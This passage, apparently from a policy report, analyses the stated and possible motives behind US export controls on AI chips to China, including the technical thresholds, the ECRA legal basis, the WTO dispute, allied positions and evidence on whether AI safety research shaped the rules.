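| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | 900 |

The A100 is 4 percent over the processing threshold and exactly at the link threshold. BIS almost certainly used it as the benchmark, as officials had in their August 2022 letter to Nvidia.

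Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculates as fast as the A100 but has links to other chips that are a third slower. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so the A800 did not need one. Nvidia also slowed the links on the H100 and sold the result as the H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the silicon in these versions as basically identical to the originals. It also cites reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its models on a few thousand H800s, with software that made up for the slower links.

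The link condition therefore did not work well, but it suggests that the rule was meant to restrict large computing systems. Link speed matters when a buyer wants to join thousands of chips into one machine, whether for AI training or for a large simulation, but hardly matters for a chip that works alone in a radar or a camera.

### The 2023 test and the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. (Only parts made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area.) According to Export Compliance Daily, the stricter of two categories covers a chip with either of the following:

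- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92

Weaker chips fall into a lesser category if they have either of these:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Exporters could send some chips in the lesser category to China after notifying BIS, which had 25 days to review the notice.

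An official told reporters that the density measure was meant to stop "chiplet workarounds", in which a buyer combines many small chips. The measure makes this much more awkward but doesn't rule it out. If a manufacturer divided an H100 into four separate chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, which is below 4,800, but would still need a licence because its density would still be 19.4. If the manufacturer divided it into ten, each chip would have a TPP of 1,582, just under the 1,600 at which the density measure starts to apply.

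The TPP threshold was enough to cover the A800 and H800 once the link condition was removed, though Export Compliance Daily reported that officials credited the density threshold. The A800's TPP of 4,992 was above the threshold, and its density of 6.04 would also have brought it under the controls.

Nvidia fit the H20 under the new limits by using silicon the size of an H100's and cutting the TPP by about 85 percent from the H100's level. The H20's TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. A chip with that score needs a licence only if its density reaches 3.2, and the H20's large area keeps its density down to 2.91.

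Nvidia did not have to weaken anything else. The H20's links are as fast as the H100's, and its memory is faster, which helps it run trained models because the chip has to keep reading the weights. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the thresholds ignore the size and speed of a chip's memory. The 2023 test was therefore well suited to restricting training but not the use of trained models. When officials restricted the H20 in April 2025, the new requirement also covered any chip that matched its memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two, according to Nvidia's filing.

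A buyer can also make up for slower chips by using more of them. About 6.7 H20s match the TPP of one H100 but use nearly four times as much electricity. So the test made large training runs in China more expensive but not impossible.

### Nuclear weapons and 64-bit arithmetic

Nuclear weapons designers rely on simulation because most nuclear powers no longer carry out test explosions. When the United States stopped underground testing, its weapons programme drove the development of computers 10,000 times more powerful than before, according to *Computational Science and Innovation* (2010). These simulations calculate heat and pressure over enormous numbers of small steps, and rounding errors can build up, so they mostly use 64-bit numbers. AI training tolerates much less precise arithmetic, with 16 bits, 8 bits or even fewer.

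TPP is a chip's highest score across number lengths, and AI chips score highest with short numbers. With 64-bit numbers, the A100 performs at most 19.5 trillion operations per second, for a score of about 1,250. The H100 performs at most 67 trillion, for a score of about 4,300. If BIS had counted only 64-bit arithmetic, both chips would have scored below the 4,800 threshold.

The mismatch has grown since then, because Nvidia has been sacrificing 64-bit speed to improve AI performance. Its B300 performs only about 1.2 trillion 64-bit operations per second, according to *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (2026), a paper about computers for astronomy. That is less than a fiftieth of the H100's 64-bit speed. Yet the B300's TPP is about 56,000, three and a half times the H100's, based on comparisons in Del Sozzo and colleagues.

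The January 2026 policy made it possible to sell China the H200 but not the B300, even though a weapons laboratory that runs traditional simulations would prefer the H200, which is as fast as the H100 in 64-bit arithmetic.

BIS's case is stronger than it looks from these numbers. The 4,800 threshold does cover at least one chip that is very good at simulation, AMD's MI250, which officials restricted in August 2022 along with Nvidia's chips. The MI250 performs about 90 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which alone gives it a score of about 5,800.

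BIS also used 64-bit arithmetic directly in the 2022 rule's definition of a supercomputer, which covers any machine that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 H100s would meet the 64-bit threshold, and about 4,500 H20s would meet the 32-bit one. The supercomputer risk that officials cited for restricting the H20 was therefore at least technically possible.

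Chip thresholds could help hinder nuclear simulation even though BIS already controlled supercomputers, because the supercomputer control depends on what the seller knows and a limit on the chips themselves does not. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned BIS that a Chinese operator could install a machine below the supercomputer limit and quietly upgrade it later with other companies' parts.

AI chips can also emulate 64-bit arithmetic. The usual method cuts each long number into short slices, multiplies the slices and adds up the results. This turns one multiplication into dozens, but AI chips do short multiplications so quickly that it can still be worthwhile. *A Precision Emulation Approach to the GPU Acceleration* (2026) describes how 8-bit units can do this with acceptable precision. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and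 Bayraktar, 2024) treats emulation as one way for scientists to cope with hardware designed for AI.

According to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), the US Energy Department has named such emulation as its fallback for precise scientific computing on AI chips. The department also maintains US nuclear weapons, and a method that works for its scientists should work for China's. The method is less obviously useful for programs that spend most of their time moving data. Most of this research is more recent than the 2022 rule, so the nuclear reason is easier to defend now than when BIS gave it.

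### Surveillance on ordinary chips

The thresholds fit the surveillance reason badly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that no Nvidia data centre chip released before 2019 meets either the 2022 thresholds or the later ones. The systems that led BIS to put SenseTime, Megvii and others on the Entity List in 2019 and 2020 almost certainly ran on chips that the 2022 rule did not restrict.

Such chips are still good enough for much of this work. Nvidia's T4, released in 2018, has a TPP of 1,040 and is below every threshold. Nvidia advertised that a single T4 could decode up to 38 high-definition video streams at once. A chip inside a camera might perform 4 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is a TPP of 32.

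The best defence is that BIS was worried about surveillance on a much larger scale. Its 2022 preamble referred to tools that process "huge amounts of data". Matching a face at a station gate takes little computing power, but searching years of video from an entire province takes far more, as does having a large language model read millions of private messages. But such work mainly involves running models, not training them. Running models is what the H20 does best, and BIS did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

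BIS could refuse a licence or add a company to the Entity List on human rights grounds without setting a technical threshold. Concern about surveillance does little to explain why it set the threshold where it did.

### Whole countries instead of military users

Nationwide controls are consistent with a purely military aim. BIS might have pursued that aim by listing only military units, weapons institutes and their suppliers, but military-civil fusion and the use of shell companies are good reasons to cover the whole country instead.

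The exemption for consumer chips is harder to explain that way. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS exempted certain chips for gaming, phones, electric cars and laptops because officials thought they did not threaten national security. The 2023 rule exempts any chip with a TPP below 4,800, whatever its density, if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090 D, a gaming card made for China, has a TPP of about 4,700 and a density of about 7.7. If Nvidia sold it for data centres, it would be in the stricter category.

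The exemption for gaming cards makes little sense if the worry was about chips inside weapons, because an army could put a gaming card in a vehicle or a drone control station more easily than an H100, which uses 700 watts and is built for a server. The exemption fits a worry about data centres better, though armies also use those to plan operations and analyse satellite images. It also spares millions of civilian buyers. BIS was more specific about why it wanted to be notified of sales of chips just below the stricter limits: a buyer with enough resources could use them "to train large-scale AI systems".

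### What 12 million TPP can do

The remote access rule of November 2026 applies above an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Together they could perform at most 750 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of that, or 300 quadrillion.

The table shows how long some training runs would take at that rate. The figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, is an estimate cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

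| Training run | Operations | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, released in 2020 | About 3 × 10²³ | 12 days |
| DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| A model at the threshold in the AI diffusion rule | 10²⁶ | More than 10 years |

Using 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times. Either way, a Chinese company can rent enough computing power to train a model like DeepSeek-R1 in a few months without triggering the new control, but cannot train a frontier model of late 2026 in any useful time. BIS may have set the threshold far below what frontier training requires because a customer can rent from several unlinked data centres, each below the limit.

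BIS wrote that it was restricting computing power sufficient for "training or running" advanced models, and the threshold makes more sense for running them than for training them. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights fit in the memory of 16 H100s, so 760 H100s could run 47 copies, each answering many users at once. An intelligence agency could do a great deal with that capacity.

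The same threshold has little to do with traditional nuclear simulation. 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s or 214 B300s. In 64-bit arithmetic, the H100s are nearly as fast as Tianhe-2, the Chinese supercomputer that BIS believed was used in nuclear explosive activities, while the B300s have only about a two-hundredth of that speed. The threshold therefore holds AI capacity roughly constant but lets simulation capacity vary greatly. A weapons laboratory would also be unlikely to send secret designs to a commercial data centre in Malaysia. This is consistent with BIS's wording in November, which referred to AI that helps to develop weapons, not to simulation.

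### The recommender exemption

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems from the remote access control, so in their case the licence requirement depends on what the chips compute, not on how many the customer rents.

The exemption is evidence against a purely economic motive. A government that mainly wanted to weaken Chinese technology companies would have little reason to exempt these systems, which companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba depend on for much of their income. The US could still have a commercial motive, because the exemption lets data centres in Asia keep these customers and keep buying American chips to serve them.

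It is also hard to reconcile with concern about surveillance, because a recommender system works by recording what each person watches, buys and lingers over, and a government could use those records to monitor its citizens.

### What controls designed for AI safety would contain

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, have drafted an agreement meant to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities before it can be made safe. It differs from the chip rules in several ways:

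- It would bind the United States and China alike.
- It would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²².
- It would allow more than 16 H100s in one place only in monitored facilities. BIS's threshold for remote access is 47 times as high.
- It would restrict research that could lead to more dangerous AI with less computing power.

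This proposal is extreme, and many people who worry about AI safety want much less, such as tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release. But the proposal also includes export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them, so export controls can be part of a safety policy. The table compares the chip rules with the features one would expect in a safety policy, strict or mild.

| Feature | In the chip rules? |
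|---|---|
| Limits on computing power for training | Yes, but only for foreign buyers and users |
| Limits on American developers | No |
| Tests of models for dangerous abilities | No |
| Conditions on developers' safety practices | No |
| Checks on what customers do with the chips | In part, through screening of remote users and the recommender exemption |
| Protection of model weights against theft | Only in the AI diffusion rule, which BIS never enforced |

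The second row is weak evidence, since BIS cannot use an export rule to stop a company from training a model in California. Even so, the November rule shows that officials saw less danger in American companies than in others. BIS exempted companies with American headquarters or parents from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, as long as they file certain reports. An American company can therefore build a very large cluster in Malaysia without telling BIS anything about the safety of its models.

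The missing safety conditions are stronger evidence, because BIS has attached many other conditions to foreign sales. The January 2026 conditions include customer screening and chip tests (Federal Register, 2026), and BIS could have also required buyers to test their models. Even in the AI diffusion rule, the measures that *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* calls "safety and security mitigations" were mostly for guarding chips and weights.

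There are practical reasons for leaving such conditions out. American officials would not trust a Chinese developer's own safety tests, and they might not want to help it build more reliable models. They would also struggle to check compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls rest on the assumption that someone can verify how a buyer uses its chips after the sale, but provide no way to do so. These reasons are weaker for friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland, where the diffusion rule would have opened data centres to inspection.

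The design of the controls therefore suggests that they mainly target AI training, with more attention to running models since 2025, but it does not show why officials chose that target. Officials could have started by restricting the A100 because they feared better Chinese weapons, wanted American companies to stay ahead, or thought that very large models were dangerous in anyone's hands.

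## How far do law and diplomacy dictate the reasons given?

The law dictated the stated reason for only one part of the controls, the limits on what Americans may do for Chinese chip factories. For the rest, BIS could choose among many reasons, including concerns about AI safety. Military reasons were the safest to give diplomatically, both at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and in talks with the Netherlands and Japan. But officials kept citing American technological leadership even after China had used that reason against them.

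### What Congress allows export controls to be for

Under ECRA's statement of policy, now in the U.S. Code, BIS may restrict exports only as far as necessary for two broad aims. One is to withhold items that would add significantly to another country's "military potential" and harm American security. The other is to significantly further American foreign policy or fulfil declared international obligations. Congress also listed more specific purposes, and every reason officials have given for the chip rules resembles at least one of them.

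| Stated reason | Closest purposes in ECRA |
|---|---|
| Military modernization | Controlling items for military programmes that could threaten the United States or its allies; preserving "qualitative military superiority" |
| WMD | Controlling items for the proliferation of such weapons |
| Surveillance | Carrying out foreign policy, including the protection of human rights |
| Cyberattacks | Controlling items for activities meant to disrupt critical infrastructure |
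| Disinformation | Carrying out foreign policy, including the promotion of democracy |
| American leadership | Maintaining leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing |

Leadership is the least straightforward of these. In ECRA, Congress said that national security requires American leadership in technology, but also that this leadership depends on American companies being competitive in global markets. It told the government to keep checking that export controls do not damage that leadership, which reads more like a warning against excessive controls than a reason to impose them. In the next section, however, Congress told the President to protect American technological advances from unauthorised transfers, particularly to threatening countries. Sullivan could therefore have cited ECRA to justify withholding chips from China, and Lutnick could have cited it to justify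 selling them.

Congress also said that the government may use export controls only after "full consideration" of their effect on the American economy. In 2022, Estevez said that nobody had ever told him to balance security against trade, which seems to conflict with this instruction.

The statement of policy ends with the condition that the government may use its powers only to further "all of the objectives" in the preceding paragraphs. Hardly any control could meet this condition literally, since the objectives range from human rights to making it easier for NATO forces to operate together. But it gives BIS a reason to mention several purposes in a preamble when one would be enough.

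### Where an AI safety reason would fit

Misuse risk fits easily within ECRA. The law's purposes include countering terrorism and the proliferation of WMD, and neither depends on which country the user comes from. BIS could have written in 2022 that a terrorist group might misuse a powerful model, as it later did in the AI diffusion rule.

Loss of control is harder to fit under these purposes, because several of the specific ones are worded for cases where someone intends harm. The purpose about infrastructure, for example, covers only activities "undertaken specifically to cause" disruption. That would exclude an AI system that shuts down a power grid while pursuing another goal. BIS could still have argued that a foreign army with an unreliable AI system is a military programme that "could pose a threat", since Congress did not say the threat has to be deliberate. Or the President could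 have made preventing AI accidents abroad a foreign policy aim, which BIS could then have cited.

Both arguments are plausible, since BIS later mentioned unintended harm in the diffusion rule, which it also issued under ECRA. So a safety reason was probably lawful, but an official who had both reasons in mind would have found the military one easier to justify.

### Americans who work for Chinese chip factories

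In October 2022 BIS restricted what people do as well as what they ship. An American engineer who keeps a Japanese machine running in a Chinese factory may not export anything from the United States, so an ordinary export control would not reach her. ECRA also covers the activities of "US persons", who include American companies and, wherever they live, American citizens and permanent residents. But it covers only activities that relate to certain subjects, which in October 2022 were:

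- nuclear explosive devices
- missiles
- chemical or biological weapons
- whole plants for making the ingredients of chemical weapons
- foreign maritime nuclear projects
- foreign military intelligence services

This list does not include chips, AI, supercomputers, surveillance or military modernization, so BIS had to connect the engineer's work to something on it. BIS argued that the factory's chips could end up in weapons research, whether or not the engineer knew it. This is why the 2022 preamble gave so much space to WMD.

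Congress had set a fairly low threshold. Under another section of the U.S. Code, Americans need a licence for activities that "may support" the development, production or use of the listed weapons. BIS can amend its rules to inform them that a particular activity counts, and in 2022 it used this power to tell the public that helping to make advanced chips in China "could involve" such support.

Several commenters thought the connection was too weak. One asked why an American who knew of no weapons use should need a licence merely because of "a BIS theory". BIS replied in October 2023 that China's use of chips in WMD-related work justified a stronger duty to find out. Another commenter called this an unprecedented shift of the burden onto companies. As precedents, BIS cited an old rule for exporters who cannot tell what kind of foreign rocket or drone their goods will serve and a 2014 rule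 on Russian oil and gas projects. The first is not a close match, because a rocket is much closer to being a weapon than a chip factory is.

BIS was most candid in its answer to topic 71. A commenter had pointed out that BIS never said whether the activities it named were the only ones that counted as support for WMD. BIS answered that the prohibition covered only a defined list of activities. It said it had written "could involve" because in certain cases the activities "may not involve WMD-related activities", but it believed there was "a significant possibility" that they could in Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. An American who disagreed could explain why in a licence application.

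BIS thus accepted that it was regulating some work unrelated to the weapons on which its power depended. The control may well be lawful, since Congress wrote "may support" rather than "supports". But "a significant possibility" that work "could" involve WMD is a low standard, and an engineer would struggle to prove that none of a factory's chips will ever reach a weapons laboratory.

Elsewhere in the same preamble, BIS went beyond the legal reason. Replying to a commenter who worried that Americans would give up their citizenship to keep working in China, BIS first said that it had expanded the control because of China's WMD programmes. It then urged Americans not to renounce their nationality "to help China engage in military advancement and human rights violations". The rule's wider aims were to prevent both, but neither aim would have been enough to support this control under the law as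 it stood in October 2022.

Eleven weeks after BIS released the 2022 rule, Congress changed the last item on the list to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". BIS could then have tried to tie the control to China's army or police, which would have been closer to its main concerns, but in October 2023 it still relied on WMD. It may have seen no need to rewrite a control that already worked. Its lawyers may also have noticed that Congress did not add these services to the list of weapons and nuclear projects for which BIS can inform Americans that they need a licence.

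Another commenter observed that no allied government had told its own citizens that work on advanced chips in China could in itself support WMD. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not dispute this in its reply in the companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It said it had revised the control to avoid unduly undermining Americans' ability to work for companies from the United States and close allies. An engineer's employer has little bearing on whether a Chinese factory makes chips for missiles, but it matters much more if the aim is to deny Chinese chipmakers any help that a friendly government does not supervise.

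The emphasis on WMD in this part of the rule is therefore much better evidence of what the law required than of what officials most wanted. An official worried about AI safety could have raised that concern here only by linking it to WMD. But BIS could have justified the control on the chips themselves by any purpose in the statement of policy.

### A request for fuller reasons

Under topic 6 of the October 2023 rule, an industry commenter asked BIS to publish the policy justifications for its current controls on electronics and computers, or at least to show them to its technical advisory committees. The commenter wrote that BIS kept asking companies for feedback on new chip controls, and that companies could give better feedback if they understood the specific rationale.

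BIS called the request somewhat outside the scope of the rule but answered it anyway. It said it tried to tell the committees about the basis and goals of its controls, "particularly during closed" sessions, and encouraged them to reassess the controls regularly, whatever the original rationale. For the new rules, it said it had made "every effort to share open source information" about its objectives.

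So a few people outside the government have heard more about the reasons than the public has. BIS's reference to open sources also suggests that it had other information, probably classified. The answer does not indicate what was said in the closed sessions, which could have covered technical background, intelligence about Chinese weapons, or concerns about AI that never appeared in a preamble.

ECRA's section on procedure requires the President to notify one committee in each chamber of Congress before changing the EAR, and to explain the "intent and rationale" of the change. These explanations may be franker than the published ones, since the President does not have to make them public.

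### Why courts are unlikely to test the reasons

Most agencies explain their rules at length partly because someone may sue. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, a court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious", and it normally judges the rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time. Congress exempted most of BIS's work under ECRA from that act, including its provisions on judicial review. A company could probably still sue BIS for violating the Constitution or plainly exceeding its powers, but it would find it very hard to get a court to decide whether BIS's reasons were good enough, or honest.

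*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows why this exemption matters. The Supreme Court reviewed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Ross said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But internal records showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court concluded that the stated reason was a pretext and sent the decision back to the department. The administration then dropped the question.

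The challengers won because the Administrative Procedure Act entitled them to a genuine explanation, and because they had emails and testimony from inside the government. Someone who suspected that BIS's military reasons were a cover for economic ones, or for fears about AI, would probably have neither that right nor that kind of evidence. Much of the evidence would be classified, and judges are reluctant to second-guess the government on national security.

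Even where the census ruling applies, officials need not state every motive. The Court said that judges may not set aside a decision merely because the agency might also have had unstated reasons. If an official restricted Nvidia's A100 partly out of fear of uncontrollable AI but wrote only about the Chinese army, the stated reason would not be a pretext as long as the concern about the army was real.

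The previous export control statute contained much the same exemption, according to *Administrative procedure and judicial review* in the U.S. Code, but it added that, where practicable, new controls should first be published as proposals, with a meaningful opportunity for public comment. Congress left this sentence out of ECRA's section on procedure. When a commenter complained that BIS had stopped consulting industry before it acted, BIS replied that most of its older rules had also taken effect without a proposal, and that ECRA allowed this.

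In October 2022 BIS cited urgency as its reason for bypassing Section 1758, the only ECRA procedure with prior public comment. A year later it argued more fully that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers. That is a good reason for speed, but officials had shown in August 2022 that they could stop sales of particular chips at once by writing to the companies. BIS might have used more letters to stop the most important sales while it took comments on a proposed rule. Instead it heard most of the objections after the rule was in force and took a year to answer them.

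Other agencies tend to put every plausible reason for a rule in its preamble in case a court rejects one of them. BIS has little need to do this, so when its preambles omit a reason, that is weaker evidence that the reason didn't matter than it would be for an agency that expects to be sued. But BIS also ran little risk of losing in court if it added a speculative reason, so legal risk does not explain why it left out AI safety.

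### China's complaint at the World Trade Organization

On December 12, 2022, China requested consultations with the United States at the WTO, the first stage of a formal dispute (DS615). *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) says that such complaints are very rare because governments have been reluctant to challenge one another's security policies at the WTO. China argued that the United States treated exports to China worse than similar exports to other members, and that the controls broke a general ban on export restrictions in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods.

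China quoted ECRA's words about maintaining American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing to support its accusation that the United States was using export controls to weaken other countries' technological development and preserve its own edge. It called the controls a "disguised restriction on trade" with political and economic motives.

The United States relied on the treaty's security exception, Article XXI, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations. These include trade that directly or indirectly supplies "a military establishment", and war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States argued that each country judges for itself what its security requires, and that the WTO cannot review the matter. Even in a friendly letter accepting Taiwan's request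 to join the consultations, Pagán (2023), the American ambassador to the WTO, repeated that security issues were not open to review.

WTO panels have not accepted that view. In 2019 a panel reviewing Russia's limits on goods in transit from Ukraine decided that it could check whether an emergency existed. It largely let Russia decide what was necessary, provided Russia acted in good faith. The next year another panel rejected part of Saudi Arabia's security defence because the Saudi government had not shown a plausible link between its security and its refusal to prosecute a broadcaster for piracy. The United States later lost disputes over its tariffs on steel and aluminium and its labelling of goods from Hong Kong. China's complaint about the chip controls had not reached a panel when Jaffe wrote in April 2026.

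If a panel heard the case, military reasons would serve the United States best. BIS's claim that advanced chips support China's armed forces fits the wording about supplying a military establishment fairly well. An AI safety reason would not fit, because a civilian company that loses control of its own model is not supplying an army. The GATT has a separate exception for measures that protect human life, but it does not permit arbitrary discrimination between countries. A panel would probably ask why American developers could buy the same chips freely.

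The military argument also has a weakness, which Czechoslovakia raised soon after the treaty was signed, when it complained about American export licences in 1949. An American official had defended the licences as a way to hold back goods that would contribute "to the military potential" of other countries, and Congress used nearly the same words in ECRA almost seventy years later. Czechoslovakia lost the vote by 17 to 1, but its objection that practically everything could be an element of "war potential" applies equally to military-civil fusion.

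China's complaint seems to have had little effect on how BIS explained its rules. Officials who feared a ruling would have cut references to leadership, but BIS kept making them. On the first page of its October 2023 preamble, it cited the passage on leadership that China had quoted against the United States ten months earlier, and in January 2026 it justified the H200 policy mainly by American leadership and superiority. BIS also wrote in the 2023 preamble that the 2022 controls were not "protective trade measures". That sounds like a reply to Beijing, but BIS was answering a commenter who favoured free trade.

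US officials had little reason to fear a WTO ruling against the controls. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body for years, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. The officials who denied in 2023 that the controls had economic aims were probably thinking more about relations with Beijing and other governments than about the WTO.

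### What the Netherlands and Japan said

American officials needed help from other governments more than they needed to win at the WTO. The Netherlands and Japan dominate production of advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. An article on JD Supra estimated that the American controls alone could set China's chip industry back a decade, but that China might recover within a couple of years with Dutch and Japanese help. The three governments reached a deal in January 2023, according to the IET's *Netherlands to block chip exports to China*.

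To persuade these governments, American officials needed reasons that the governments could give as their own. The Dutch government would have to explain to parliament why a Dutch company, ASML, should lose sales, and "as large of a lead as possible" for the United States would have been a poor argument.

The need for allies affected even the formal reason for control. In 2022 BIS placed the newly controlled chipmaking equipment under "regional stability". In October 2023 it added controls under "national security" and explained that it anticipated an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement. A proposal to that group has to be based on military uses.

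The Dutch government announced its plans in a letter to parliament on March 8, 2023. WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023) quotes the government as saying that chips were of great strategic importance for "future military and civilian applications". Digital Policy Alert's *Announced export controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment* summarises its three aims as keeping Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as military applications and WMD, preventing long-term strategic dependencies, and maintaining Dutch technological leadership. The third is much the same as the American aim that China had attacked, and the Dutch government stated it openly less than three months after China's complaint.

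When the Dutch published the measure in June, they emphasised security. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said they had acted "on national security grounds" (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). In the explanatory memorandum, quoted by Mayer Brown (2023), the government wrote that chips made with the controlled machines could make "a crucial contribution to certain advanced military applications" and help to develop weapons of mass destruction. It concluded that uncontrolled exports had implications for public security. This wording also follows European Union law, which lets a member state control dual-use goods outside the common European list for reasons of public security or human rights, but not to protect its technological lead.

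The Dutch government widened its export controls in September 2024, again citing the country's security interests. It stressed that it would judge each application separately and that the measure was "not an export ban" (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). The controls apply to all destinations outside the EU, so the government did not have to single out China.

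Japan was similarly careful. When it announced controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in March 2023, its economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the aim was to prevent the military use of advanced technology and that Japan had no particular country in mind. Both governments cited military use, the reason they shared with Washington, but avoided the American language about China. Neither mentioned dangers from AI itself in these statements.

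An AI safety argument for the controls might later have found some support in the Netherlands and Japan, which both signed the Bletchley declaration on AI risks in November 2023. But China signed it too, and could have replied that a shared danger called for limits on American companies as well. The Dutch and Japanese governments already had their first controls in force by the time they signed.

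## Can stated reasons show whether safety research influenced the controls?

Stated reasons reveal little about whether AI safety research influenced the chip controls. They can help trace borrowed wording, but they are weak evidence of motive and almost no evidence of what officials would have done without the research. Careers and dates are more informative, and show that people from two research bodies helped design the controls, though their public arguments were mostly about competition with China.

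### Four claims about influence

Someone who says that safety research influenced the controls may mean any of four things:

- Motive: officials restricted chips partly because they feared AI that would be dangerous whoever built it.
- Method: people with that fear worked out how to limit AI through chips, and officials used the method for reasons of their own.
- Wording: officials took phrases, thresholds or technical designs from safety research.
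- Difference: without these people, the controls would have come later, covered less or never come at all.

Each claim can be true without the others. An official who cares only about the Chinese army might copy a threshold from a paper on runaway AI because it was convenient. Another might fear losing control of AI and support a rule that defence officials had designed for military reasons. Safety could also be part of the motive without affecting the outcome, if the military reasons alone were enough to produce the same rule.

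| Claim | What a stated reason can show |
|---|---|
| Motive | A safety reason in a rule would be fair evidence. Its absence is weak evidence, because law and diplomacy favour military reasons. |
| Method | Little, because BIS seldom explains where an idea came from. |
| Wording | A good deal, if the wording is unusual and an earlier text has it. |
| Difference | Almost nothing, because a preamble explains the rule that officials made, not the one they would have made otherwise. |

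BIS gave some credit to outsiders. In October 2023 it wrote that the concerns behind its revisions had come to light through "open-source reporting, public comments, and the intelligence community". Three weeks later, Kendler credited civil society experts, along with industry and government. But according to WTTL, she thanked one group in particular, the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, for its "tremendous help" in defining total processing performance, the most important measure in the rule. The best-documented outside help with that measure therefore came from a committee with industry members, not from a safety organisation.

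### Weighing a phrase

A phrase in a rule, however striking, is evidence for a claim only if officials would be more likely to write it if the claim were true than if it were false. The higher the ratio of those two probabilities, the stronger the evidence.

Suppose that a reader, before opening the October 2023 rule, puts the chance that it had a safety motive at 30 percent. If it did, the chance that BIS would mention frontier AI is 80 percent. If it didn't, the chance is still 50 percent, because the term was in common use by autumn 2023 and an official worried only about China's army might well have used it too. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

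In 1,000 imaginary cases, 300 have a safety motive, and BIS mentions frontier AI in 240 of those. The other 700 have no safety motive, and BIS mentions frontier AI in 350 of them. Once the reader has seen the phrase, only the 590 cases that contain it remain, and 240 of them have a safety motive:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.24 / 0.59 ≈ 41%

The phrase raises the estimated probability of a safety motive from 30 to about 41 percent, which is still less than half. This result depends heavily on the assumption that officials without a safety motive had a 50 percent chance of using the phrase. If that chance were 20 percent, the estimate would be 63 percent.

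BIS's military reasons, by the same logic, barely count against a safety motive. Officials would almost certainly have given them in either case.

Similar reasoning applies to silence about loss of control. Suppose that officials with a safety motive would leave loss of control out of a chip rule 90 percent of the time, and officials without one would leave it out 98 percent of the time. Silence then lowers the estimated probability of a safety motive from 30 to 28 percent or, for a reader who has already counted the frontier wording, from 41 to 39 percent. Silence would matter much more if officials with a safety motive left it out only half the time, lowering the estimate from 30 to 18 percent.

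There is some evidence that people with safety concerns adjust their words to their audience. Jason Matheny led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, then worked in the Biden White House and later became president of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In April 2023, he told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the Pentagon should invest in controls built into AI chips to prevent the development of large models "without security safeguards" (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*).

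Matheny made nearly the same proposal to the House Science Committee in June, this time writing of models that lack "safety and security safeguards". He also proposed research on designing agents that keep to a set of values in all situations, which is a core problem of AI alignment. Hendrix (2023, *Transcript*) posted a record of the hearing, where CSET's executive director also testified.

The one-word difference may be an accident of editing, but Matheny also left the research on values, a clear safety concern, out of his list for the Armed Services subcommittee. He omitted a concern he held when addressing a military audience, so the absence of such concerns from a rule about military technology is weak evidence that the officials who wrote it had none.

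A repeated phrase also shouldn't be counted as new evidence each time, because BIS reuses its own text and borrows from other parts of the government. Its December 2024 sentence about non-experts and WMD, for example, closely follows Biden's executive order. If three appearances of the frontier wording each multiplied the odds by 1.6, as the first one did, the estimate would rise from 30 to 64 percent, even though the later two may add no evidence.

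### Earlier versions of BIS's 2023 questions

If BIS borrowed from safety research anywhere in the October 2023 rule, it probably did so in its questions to the public about cloud customers and networked chips, because researchers had published on both subjects.

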